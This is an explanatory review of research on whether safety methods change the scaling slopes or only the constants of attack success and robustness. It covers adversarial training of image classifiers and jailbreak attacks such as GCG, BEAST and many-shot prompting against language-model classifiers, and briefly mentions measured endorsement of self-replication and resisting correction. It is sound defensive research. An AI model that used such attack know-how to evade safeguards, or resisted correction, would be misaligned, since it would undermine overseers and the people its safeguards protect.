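# Do Safety Interventions Change Scaling Slopes or Only Shift Constants?

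## What it means to change a slope, a constant or a limit

Machine-learning systems tend to improve in a regular way as developers add resources. A language model with ten times as much training text, or ten times as many adjustable parameters, usually makes fewer errors, and its developers could have predicted the proportional reduction from smaller models. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. They find it empirically by training a series of models of increasing size, plotting some measure of performance against the resource, and finding the curve that runs closest to the points.

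Safety can also be plotted as a scaling curve, where the outcome might be how often an attack on a model succeeds and the resource might be the model's size or the attacker's spending. Because models, attackers' budgets and defenders' budgets all keep growing, a safety method's effect on the whole curve matters more than its effect at one point. A method can multiply the attacker's costs by a fixed factor, change how fast those costs rise, or set a limit that no amount of spending can overcome. The difference became a practical worry in 2024, when researchers at Anthropic reported that ordinary safety training delayed one kind of attack without changing how steeply the attack gained from extra effort.

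Most of the attacks discussed here are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. A many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour, which the model tends to continue. A repeated-sampling attack submits many random variations of one request until one succeeds. Attack effort is the compute, attempts, example dialogues or hours of expert work that the attacker uses. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the unwanted behaviour.

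Some defences change the model. Refusal training fine-tunes it to decline harmful requests, using either examples or reinforcement learning (training through rewards). In adversarial training, developers attack the model themselves, then train it on the attack inputs paired with correct responses. They can also filter the training data to remove dangerous material. Other defences apply only when someone uses the model. Developers can allow it more reasoning compute, the computation it uses to think before it answers. They can add a screening classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. They can also add a monitor, a model that reads another model's actions or reasoning to detect misbehaviour.

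### The power law and its three parts

Many scaling curves fit a power law plus a constant:

y = C·x^(−a) + K

Here x is the resource and y is the measured outcome. The exponent a sets how fast y falls as x grows. C is the size of the falling part when x equals 1, and K is the limit y approaches as x grows.

When K is zero and a = 0.5, four times the resource halves y and a hundred times the resource cuts it to a tenth, whatever the starting amount. For any a, as long as K is zero, taking logarithms gives log y = log C − a·log x, the equation of a straight line. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten, a is the line's steepness, or slope, and C sets its height. Changing a tilts the line, while changing C only moves it up or down, which is why papers also call C the intercept or offset. When K is above zero, the line becomes a curve that is almost straight at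 first and then flattens out towards the height K, its limit.

Small differences in slope have large consequences. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how test error falls as training data increases. The exponent was about 0.066 for models that predict the next word and about 0.30 for speech recognition, so doubling the data cuts the error by about 4 percent in the first case and 19 percent in the second. Halving the error takes about ten times as much data for speech recognition and nearly 39,000 times as much for next-word prediction.

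Hestness and colleagues also sketched where the straight line stops. With very little data, models do no better than guessing, and the curve is flat. A long power-law stretch follows, and then the curve flattens again at an error that more data cannot reduce. They had not reached this last region on any real application. Studies usually don't reach it, and a curve that has not begun to flatten gives very little information about K.

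### Telling a slope from a constant

One way to compare the curves with and without a method is to calculate how many times as much of the resource the worse curve needs to reach the same outcome. If the curves have the same slope and no limit, this factor is (C₁/C₂)^(1/a), which doesn't depend on the amount of the resource, x. If the slopes differ, the factor grows or shrinks as a power of x. An intervention therefore changes a slope only if its effect depends on how much of the resource there is. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) apply this test to language model training in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They plot the factor, which they call the compute multiplier, against compute, and count a flat curve as a gain in the constant and a rising one as a gain in the exponent.

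One can also compare the outcomes at equal resources. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, divide one error by another and fit the ratio as

G(F) = γ·F^(Δβ)

where F is the resource, γ the initial gap, and Δβ the difference between the two rates of improvement. A Δβ of zero means that the gap persists in proportion at every scale. They advise against interpreting Δβ at all unless a statistical test separates it from zero, which is good advice for safety data, where a curve often has only a handful of points.

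The test works in one direction only, because an effect can depend on scale without any change of exponent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give an example in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In 2022, Chinchilla scaling replaced an older rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. They calculate that the gain from the switch first shrinks with compute and then grows. Two pure power laws cannot produce that pattern, because the factor between them can only rise or only fall. A difference in limits also looks like a difference in slopes. The factor climbs steeply as the target approaches the level where the worse curve flattens, and beyond that level it is infinite.

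### Every slope needs a named axis

Whether a method changes the slope depends on which resource is being scaled. Model size, training compute, attack effort and reasoning compute each have their own curve, and a method can change the slope of one curve but only the constant of another. For instance, refusal training might multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs by the same factor at every level of effort, yet require a steadily smaller share of total training compute as models grow.

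Held and colleagues saw such a split in how well models handle regional varieties of English. When they enlarged the models at a fixed amount of training text, some varieties gained on American English and others fell behind. When they added text at a fixed model size, the varieties' lines stayed almost perfectly parallel, so their relative standing barely changed.

A claim about slopes or constants also has to name the outcome, because the same change in training can shift the constant for one outcome and change the slope for another. Hestness and colleagues trained character-level language models with two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. As the amount of data grew, error fell with almost the same exponent under both, 0.095 for Adam and 0.094 for plain stochastic gradient descent, and Adam lowered the curve by about 5 percent, which is a shift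 in the constant. But the model size needed to fit the data grew with an exponent of 0.92 under Adam and 0.78 under gradient descent, which is a change in slope.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's resistance to a many-shot attack after n example dialogues is C·n^(−a), and that the attack works once resistance falls to 1. The attacker then needs n = C^(1/a) examples. Since y is now resistance, the defender wants the curve to stay high, which means a large C, a small a and a high K. For test error, developers want the reverse.

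| Starting point | Examples needed | After doubling C | After halving a |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 4, a = 0.5 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| C = 16, a = 0.5 | 256 | 1,024 | 65,536 |

Doubling C quadruples the effort the attack takes in both rows. Halving a squares the effort, so this change helps more when the model was stronger to begin with. In general, multiplying C by k multiplies the effort by k^(1/a), and dividing a by s raises the effort to the power s.

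Changing a constant can still matter, and how much depends on the existing slope. When a is 0.1 instead of 0.5, doubling C multiplies the required effort by 1,024. A flatter slope is not always an improvement. If a method halves the slope in the second row but also lowers C from 16 to 2, the attack needs 16 examples instead of 256. The new curve overtakes the old one only at 4,096 examples, long after the attack has succeeded.

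Adding a limit K above 1 means that resistance never falls to 1, so no amount of effort is enough. Of the three changes, only this one stops the attack permanently. A K below 1 only increases the effort needed. With C = 4, a = 0.5 and K = 0.5, the attacker needs 64 examples, the same number as if C were doubled with no limit.

### How much time a factor buys

If attack effort doubles every T months, then a defence that multiplies the required effort by F delays the attack by

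t = T·log₂(F)

If the doubling time T is six months, a factor of 4 is two doublings, or a delay of one year. A defence that multiplies C by k causes a delay of (T/a)·log₂(k).

Suppose an attacker can use only one example today, and that number doubles every six months. In the first row of the table, this attacker gets through after two years. Doubling C extends the wait to three years, and halving a extends it to four. In the second row, the corresponding waits are four, five and eight years. Doubling C adds one year in both rows, while halving a doubles the wait. This assumes a steady doubling time, but attackers who find a more efficient method can skip several doublings at once.

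### Correction cost

Attack effort is the attacker's side of the ledger. On the defender's side the natural quantity is the correction cost, the training effort needed to bring one kind of failure below a fixed rate in a model of a given size. One can write it as

B(N) = b·N^c

where N is model size. This curve normally rises, so there is no minus sign, and the defender wants both b and c to be small. The definition follows Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, who calls the quantity the alignment burden and insists that each measurement state the resource, the training method, the model's starting condition and the safety target.

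If a developer's safety budget grows in proportion to N, the correction takes up a share B(N)/N = b·N^(c−1) of that budget. The share rises with N only if c is greater than 1. Suppose N grows a hundredfold, and the budget with it. If c is 0.5, the correction costs ten times as much, so its share falls to a tenth. If c is 1, the share stays the same. If c is 1.5, the share grows tenfold, and as N keeps growing the correction eventually costs more than the whole budget.

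Canale notes that if the budget grows as N^β, the threshold for c is β. This matters because compute budgets tend to grow faster than N. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, and under the Chinchilla rule developers increase both in proportion, so it grows as N². A developer who devotes a fixed share of training compute to safety can therefore cover any c below 2.

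Estimating c from small models can be misleading. Suppose that two failures need correcting and that the total cost is 10·N^0.5 + 0.1·N^1.5, with N counted in multiples of the smallest model (these numbers are also invented). The second failure accounts for 1 percent of the cost at N = 1, half at N = 100, and 99 percent at N = 10,000. A power law fitted to the costs at N = 1 and N = 100 has an exponent of about 0.65, but between N = 100 and N = 10,000 the exponent is about 1.35. Canale proves that whenever the total is a sum of such power laws, a fit on small models underestimates the cost for larger ones, and the growth of the total eventually approaches that of the term with the largest exponent. This is a reason to measure each kind of failure separately.

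### What has changed slopes in ordinary machine learning

Hestness and colleagues provide a baseline for how often anything changes a slope, against which safety methods can be compared. Their experiments covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and took roughly 50 years of processor time. Better designs lowered the error but did not change the exponent, which sets the slope. Two quite different network designs for predicting words had exponents within about 1 percent of each other, as did two designs for speech recognition. Hestness and colleagues wrote, "We have yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent."

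Researchers have since found some changes that alter the slope. The clearest case is the move from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one step at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at small scale and fitted exponents, against compute, of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the reducible part of the error (what lies above K) down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. When they removed four improvements made since 2017 from a Transformer, its exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, so nearly all of the benefit of those improvements came from the constant.

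The same fits show why constants should not be compared when slopes differ. The LSTM's C is lower than the Transformer's (39.7 versus 86.2), but C is the value of the curve at x = 1, which here means a single arithmetic operation, far too little compute to train a model. The two lines cross near 10^13 operations, so the Transformer does better throughout the fitted range, which starts at 10^16.

Extrapolations are also sensitive to errors in the slope. From these and other estimates, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that algorithms had become about 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, and the curve still passed through the measured error at 10^16 operations, the estimate would range from 485 to 35,860.

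Chen and colleagues make the most careful recent case that an exponent can be changed on purpose. They start training with a shallower network and copy some of its layers partway through to make it deeper. A standard Transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match the grown model at 10^18 operations, and 1.55 times as much at 10^20. They then trained one model with eight times the largest compute used in the fit, and its error was slightly below the predicted curve. Other changes in the same experiments, such as giving each repeated block of layers its own parameters instead of sharing them, changed only the constant.

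The effect is real but slow: the multiplier rises from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute, or about 9 percent per tenfold. Over a single doubling it would rise by less than 3 percent, about as much as it moved when the researchers re-tuned their remaining training settings. Poor tuning can also hide a change of slope. When the researchers trained one of their modified designs with the standard Transformer's settings, its advantage in the exponent disappeared. A safety study that covers a narrow range, or tunes its method at only one model size, could easily report a change in the constant when the slope has changed, or the reverse.

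Liu and Gore (2026), by contrast, argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic mechanisms fix the exponents for all current language models. In their account, error falls with the one-third power of training time and in inverse proportion to the network's width and depth, while the details of data and design change only the coefficients. Published model families fit this picture fairly well, though Liu and Gore concede that their evidence for width and depth is weaker in the first family they examine. Their prediction for new designs assumes that the mechanisms stay the same, and growing a network during training may well change how it uses its depth. Their paper therefore conflicts less with that of Chen and colleagues than the titles suggest. Both papers also treat constants as the usual thing to improve, and Chen and colleagues say so outright.

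The evidence on whether changing the optimizer changes the slope is mixed. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) raised an exponent from about 0.12 to 0.31 by changing the optimizer in a simplified mathematical model, but they leave open whether the result carries over to large language models. Gundlach and colleagues saw little difference in slope between two optimizers on small Transformers. Held and colleagues found that Muon, a newer optimizer, had a clear lead at small scale but lost much of it as models grew.

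The composition of the training data, which developers control, may be a better candidate for changing a slope. Across ten national varieties of English, Held and colleagues found that a variety's slope relative to American English correlated with the number of English speakers online in that country (0.82 to 0.84). The starting gaps showed no clear relation to that number. The correlation covers only ten countries and uses internet users as a proxy for the share of training text, so it doesn't show that adding text would change a slope. Different risks also have different slopes, even without any safety method. When Held and colleagues measured how likely models were to endorse statements associated with AI risk, endorsement of self-improvement, influence-seeking and self-replication rose over a hundredfold range of compute, while endorsement of scheming and of resisting correction stayed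 flat or fell.

Limits can also change, sometimes through simple methods. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how low the error could go with unlimited compute when the training data is fixed at 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For a single well-tuned model, the fitted curve flattens at an error of 3.43, however large the model is. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowers the limit to 3.34, and three modest models together already achieve a lower error than the fit predicts for a single model of any size.

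In reinforcement learning, the curve rises towards a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 processor-hours to study how language models improve at mathematics problems. Most of the design choices they tried changed how quickly training approached the ceiling but barely moved the ceiling. An exception was a more precise number format in the model's final layer, which raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Some methods that did best with little compute had lower ceilings and fell behind when compute was increased.

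## Adversarial training of image classifiers

An image classifier assigns each picture to a category, such as cat or truck. In 2013 researchers found that changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice could make classifiers fail. Adversarial training became the main defence.

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change every pixel of a test image, but no colour value by more than 8 out of 255, about 3 percent. Researchers call such a change a bounded perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Most groups measure it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks the results.

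Adversarial training minimises the loss, a measure of error, on the worst perturbation the bound allows:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, and f_θ the network with parameters θ. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses δ to raise the loss, and in the outer minimum, the developer chooses θ to lower it. Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical, so developers approximate it, typically in ten small steps. Each step changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then moves any pixel that has passed the bound back to it. A training update therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

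Along these curves, the defender's training compute grows while the bound and the attack stay fixed, so the curves don't show what a less restricted attacker could do.

### The fitted law for CIFAR-10

The most detailed curves come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of a standard design, the WideResNet, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training sets held 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, which came from seven image generators of differing quality. Their main fit is

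L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and L a loss that mixes errors on clean and attacked test images. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, and E is the limit.

If developers split compute optimally between N and D, the part of the loss above E falls as compute to the power −0.12. Using ten times the compute reduces this part by about 24 percent, and halving it takes about 370 times the compute.

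Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where zero is a perfect match. Their fitted parameters, and their conversion from loss to accuracy, imply these limits:

| FID of the training images | B | Limit E | Robust accuracy at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.26 | 4.6 | 0.74 | 70% |
| 6.79 | 5.6 | 0.67 | 76% |
| 1.65 (their best generator) | 7.5 | 0.56 | 84% |
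| 0 (hypothetical) | 9.9 | 0.48 | 90% |

These accuracies are for an attack slightly weaker than AutoAttack, which would give results about a point lower.

The fit also showed that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of training data. With the same compute, a network less than a third as large reached 71.59%, about one percentage point better. Bartoldson and colleagues then spent more than 10^21 operations on a network with 366 million parameters and reached 73.71%, a record at the time.

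The fitted curve implies that a tenfold increase in compute over that run would add about 2.4 points of robust accuracy, and another tenfold increase about 1.8 more. At 10^25 operations, thousands of times the record budget, robust accuracy would be about 80%. With the best generator's images, it would stay below 85% however much compute was used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

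The limit is an extrapolation, since the record network's loss was still well above it. A second formula, in which poor images stop helping sooner, fits all seven generators and gives a limit of 0.52 for perfect images instead of 0.48. A loss of 0.52 corresponds to about 87% accuracy.

### Images that people also misread

A limit below 100% could come from the training method or from the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that their best network had misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, labelled them. The people got about 64% right on average, but did much better on the same images before the attack. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, very close to the fitted limit.

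The team classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer clearly fitted. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. For 39 percent of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the network. The attack had, for example, made a horse look like a dog while staying within the bound. A classifier that labels such an image by what it now shows is marked wrong.

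With the invalid images removed, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. This suggests that the limit near 90% comes largely from the benchmark, while most of the gap between 74% and 90% comes from the method. The content was still recognisable in 72% of the images the network failed on.

The close match between the two 90 percent figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The second formula would have put the limit three points lower, and three colleagues are a small and unusual sample. They also saw only images designed to fool a network, so the study doesn't measure how well people would handle images designed to fool them. The share of invalid images may not be fixed either. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often, so the highest achievable score might fall as networks improve.

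Wrongly labelled cases in any safety benchmark will limit the score in this way, and better defences can't raise that limit.

### Compute alone, and compute with more data

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 CIFAR-10 classifiers, with training compute varying by a factor of about a hundred. They took the best classifier at each level of compute and fitted a power law relating robust accuracy to compute. The exponent was 0.01, so ten times the compute would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%. They concluded that increasing compute alone was neither an effective nor an efficient way to make classifiers robust.

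The exponent of 0.01 can't be compared directly with the 0.12 in the later study, because the first describes accuracy and the second describes the loss above the limit. When converted into accuracy, the curve of Bartoldson and colleagues has a local exponent of about 0.014 near their record run, so the two groups nearly agree on how slowly accuracy rises. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which studies the same question in text models, cites both papers as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution in vision.

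The later record run lies well above the curve that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted. It reached 73.71% accuracy with perhaps a few dozen times the compute of their largest runs, while their power law predicts about 62% for that much compute. Their own best classifier reached 60.14%. More and better synthetic images and a better-tuned recipe probably account for most of the difference. Their curve may also be a few points too low. When they repeated a published set-up with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, they got only 59.92% and could not find out why. A power law in accuracy also cannot hold forever, because it eventually passes 100%.

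Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that classifiers gained more from compute when the training set included synthetic images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, pushed this much further with real photographs. They worked on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 categories, with a bound half as wide as the CIFAR-10 one. They used vision transformers, which apply the Transformer design to images. Some of their runs show how much the data mattered:

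| Network | Training images | Compute, relative to the smallest run | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet (1.3 million) | 1 | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet | 3.4 | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet | 11 | 54.9% |
| Large | plus a 13-million-image set | 3.4 | 56.1% |
| Huge | plus a 13-million-image set | 16 | 60.5% |
| Huge | plus more than a billion web images | 77 | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, moving from the large to the huge network more than tripled the compute and added 0.2 points of accuracy. Adding the 13-million-image set to the large network's training added 1.4 points for the same compute. Across the whole table, accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but by only about 2 points when the training images stayed the same. The small dataset limited accuracy, and more compute could improve it again once the dataset grew.

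The largest network, with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the previous best, which used about a twelfth of the compute. It was also more robust than earlier networks to two other types of perturbation that it wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation, but they didn't fit a scaling law, and they changed model, data and training length together. We therefore can't tell from their runs where an ImageNet limit lies or how many invalid images the test contains.

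### The record since 2024

The top robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has barely risen. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) added a filter to the finished 73.71% network, without retraining it, that replaces small fluctuations in the network's internal signals with their average value. This raised robust accuracy to 75.28%, which in July 2026 was still the highest figure among the 98 leaderboard entries from 2018 to 2024 that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined. The same network labels 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, about 6 points below the best ordinary classifier.

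Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, came close with a vision transformer that reached 74.97%. It had fewer parameters than the 73.71% network and used a sixth as many distinct synthetic images, which were of slightly lower quality. On ImageNet, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reported 71.54%, half a point above the 2024 result.

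In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reported a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 76.63%, for a network that had no adversarial training. Its defence includes randomness, so the researchers used a version of AutoAttack that averages over random draws. The result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard, and a slope can't be estimated from a single accuracy figure. Adversarially trained image encoders are also used in vision-language models, where, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), they help extra reasoning compute improve results.

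### Which changes moved the curve

More compute moves a classifier along its scaling curve without shifting the curve. The same is true of a larger network or more images of a similar kind, if the curve is plotted against network size and data. Developers can shift the curve only by changing how they use these resources.

Most of the successful changes seem to improve the constant. Bartoldson and colleagues got better results from the same compute by training a smaller network on more images. Wang and colleagues trained mostly on shrunken images with a weak attack, then briefly on full-sized images with a stronger one. They estimate that their largest run would otherwise have needed about 20 times as much compute. The MeanSparse filter adds 1.57 points, which is roughly the gain the fitted CIFAR-10 curve predicts from a fourfold increase in compute. Amini and colleagues found that the filter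 helped networks of several sizes and designs, but nobody has measured a full scaling curve with and without it.

Better synthetic images are the clearest case of a change in the limit. In the fitted law, replacing images of FID 14.26 with those from the best generator lowers the loss by about 0.10 with 5 million images and by about 0.14 with 100 million. The benefit grows with the amount of data even though the exponents are the same at both quality levels. However, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the exponents on one generator's images and held them fixed while estimating the effect of quality, so they did not test whether quality also changes the slope.

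Part of this gain may also come from overlap between the training and test images. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RobustBench* that large synthetic training sets contain near-duplicates of the test images, because the sets are so large and the generators imitate the same kind of image. Training on only the 1 percent of synthetic images most similar to the test set could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. If better generators produce more near-duplicates, some of the fall in the limit would not carry over to new images.

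The evidence for a changed slope is weak. The strongest comes from the vision transformer. When Wu and colleagues trained their larger network five times as long, it gained 2.8 points, whereas on the WideResNet curve, five times the compute adds about 2 points at that level of accuracy. But this compares one pair of training runs with a fitted curve, and tuning could easily explain a difference of less than a point.

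## Adversarial training of language-model classifiers

The image experiments held the attack fixed and increased only the defender's compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Nikolaus Howe, Ian McKenzie and colleagues (final version 2025), scales the attack as well. Most of its experiments turn language models into classifiers that choose between two labels. Each answer is either right or wrong, and even very small models can do most of these tasks well when they aren't under attack, so the team could compare models across a more than thousandfold range of sizes.

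### Models, tasks and attacks

The team used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia is a research family in which every size was trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, and the team used ten sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5, from Alibaba, is a stronger family, which the team used in sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that picks a label, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples of the task.

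There were six classification tasks:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive or negative?
- Helpful: in which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful?
- Harmless: in which of two conversations is the assistant more harmless?
- PasswordMatch: are these two strings the same?
- WordLength: which of these two words is longer?

Helpful and Harmless were by far the hardest tasks, and no model reached 75% accuracy on either. A seventh task, StrongREJECT, was generative. The team asked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged whether an attack had turned a refusal into an answer. They attacked these chat models but did not adversarially train them, so the adversarial training results below all come from classifiers.

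The attack success rate counts only examples that the model handled correctly before the attack. Otherwise a weak model's ordinary mistakes would look like a lack of robustness.

All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input, normally at the end. RandomToken tries random strings until one works. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to improve the string one token at a time. BEAST builds the string token by token without gradients, keeping the most promising candidates. The team ran GCG separately on each input, which makes it much stronger than a search for one string that works on every input.

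### Size without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues first attacked models trained only on the task. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, however, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against a 124-million-parameter one, and on WordLength size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam.

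Part of this noise is random. In an earlier report from the same project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) took Pythia checkpoints from different points in the last 3 percent of pretraining and fine-tuned each one on the same task. The resulting models differed widely in robustness. Random factors of this kind could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

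Other kinds of classifier also show no regular relationship between size and robustness. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a reward model, which scores answers to train another model. The version with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion, and an attack that inserts sentences succeeded more often as size grew. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the smaller version did better in two families of safety classifier. The smaller version of Google's ShieldGemma scored 62.4% and the larger 54.7%, while the smaller version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% and the larger 48.4%.

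StrongREJECT was the exception, where robustness rose steadily with model size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' earlier safety training, arguing that larger models learn more from each example of it.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) later measured the computation needed to attack chat models directly, counting the operations an attacker needs, on average, to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Between the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, that number rose twentyfold for GCG, from 20 trillion to 400 trillion, but only 2.8 times for an attack that wraps the request in ready-made templates. After ten steps, GCG's success rate was 99% on the small model and 73% on the large one, while the template attack's was 99% and 94%.

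Much of the twentyfold increase is just the extra compute needed to run a larger model. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, and most of GCG's computation consists of running the model.

### How success grows with attack compute

From the attacker's side the picture is much more orderly. Success rose smoothly with attack compute for every model, task and attack that Howe and colleagues tried. To describe the rise they used the odds of success, which are the chance that the attack works divided by the chance that it fails. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1, and a rate of 10% means odds of 1/9. With ρ for the success rate and κ for attack compute, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

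log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a·log₁₀ κ + b

Raising ten to the power of each side gives ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10^b·κ^a, so the odds follow an exact power law. Solving for ρ gives

ρ = 10^b·κ^a / (1 + 10^b·κ^a)

When success is rare, 10^b·κ^a is much smaller than 1 and the denominator is close to 1. Then

ρ ≈ 10^b·κ^a

and the success rate itself follows a power law, with slope a and constant 10^b. At the other end, when the attack nearly always works, the failure rate is approximately 10^(−b)·κ^(−a), so failures die out with the same exponent. Here a smaller slope is better for the defender.

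Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.5 and the attack succeeds 1% of the time with one unit of compute.

| Attack compute | Odds of success | Success rate | Power law for small rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0101 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.101 | 9.2% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 50% | 101% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1 | 91% | 1,010% |

The simple power law works well up to about 10% but is useless by 50%. Using the odds instead gives one straight line over the whole range, so a defence can be judged by how it changes the slope a and the intercept b. In this example, a defence that cuts the odds tenfold at every level of compute lowers b by 1, and the attacker can offset this by using a hundred times as much compute.

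Under the formula, enough compute brings the attacker's success rate arbitrarily close to 100% as long as a is above zero. If the model had some resistance that no amount of compute could overcome, it would show up only as a bend in the line at high attack compute.

To compare models of different sizes, the team divided attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the model. One step of an attack costs roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. In the Pythia family so does pretraining, since every model read the same amount of text. The same fraction of pretraining compute therefore buys about the same number of attack steps at every size. (For Qwen2.5 the team had to estimate how much text each model had read.)

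On this measure, larger models were usually harder to attack, and their slope a was often smaller. Under GCG, the slope fell with size for Pythia on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, but size hardly mattered on PasswordMatch and WordLength. Under BEAST on Spam, larger models had worse slopes in both families. For Qwen2.5 on Harmless, the team warns that a line fitted through the slopes rises with size even though the larger models appear to do better. So model size can change the slope of the attacker's curve, but not reliably enough to predict the effect on a new task from these results.

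### The training loop

Adversarial training starts from the fine-tuned classifier and repeats four steps.

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the current version of the model, and add the results to a growing pool with their correct labels.
2. Put together 1,000 examples for this round. Up to 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent examples and for those the model finds hardest, and the rest are ordinary training examples.
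3. Train the model on these 1,000 examples.
4. Save a copy of the model for testing, then start again with a slightly stronger attack.

The last step is needed because a model soon learns to withstand an attack of fixed strength, and the search then stops finding useful examples. Over a full run, the team raised GCG from 8 steps to 64. They tested the saved checkpoints on 500 new examples, with attacks of up to 128 steps. They trained all the Pythia sizes this way, but Qwen2.5 only up to 7 billion parameters.

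On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

Adversarial training can reduce attack success with very little compute. Howe and colleagues compared Pythia models on Spam before and after adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, equivalent to pretraining on 3 million of the 300 billion tokens. An attack using a millionth of pretraining compute succeeded half the time before this training and less than 10% of the time after it. In terms of the fit, the odds of success fell from 1 to below 1/9. However, we can't determine from one attack strength whether a or b fell. Success against the trained models still rose smoothly with attack compute, with no sign of a level of training at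 which more attack compute stopped helping.

Larger Pythia models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given success rate because they started with an advantage. The improvement per round was about the same at every size, so model size shifts the curve of success rate against training rounds without changing its slope. For a given amount of compute, the larger models do worse, because each round takes more compute and they don't save enough rounds to make up for it.

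In the 2024 experiments, larger models also seemed to settle at a lower attack success rate than smaller ones after 30 rounds. That comparison stopped at 1 billion parameters and gave every size the same number of rounds, so small models received far less compute. The later recipe brought every size below 5%, so a high floor for small models is unlikely, although the floors could still differ below 5%.

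### Robustness against attacks not used in training

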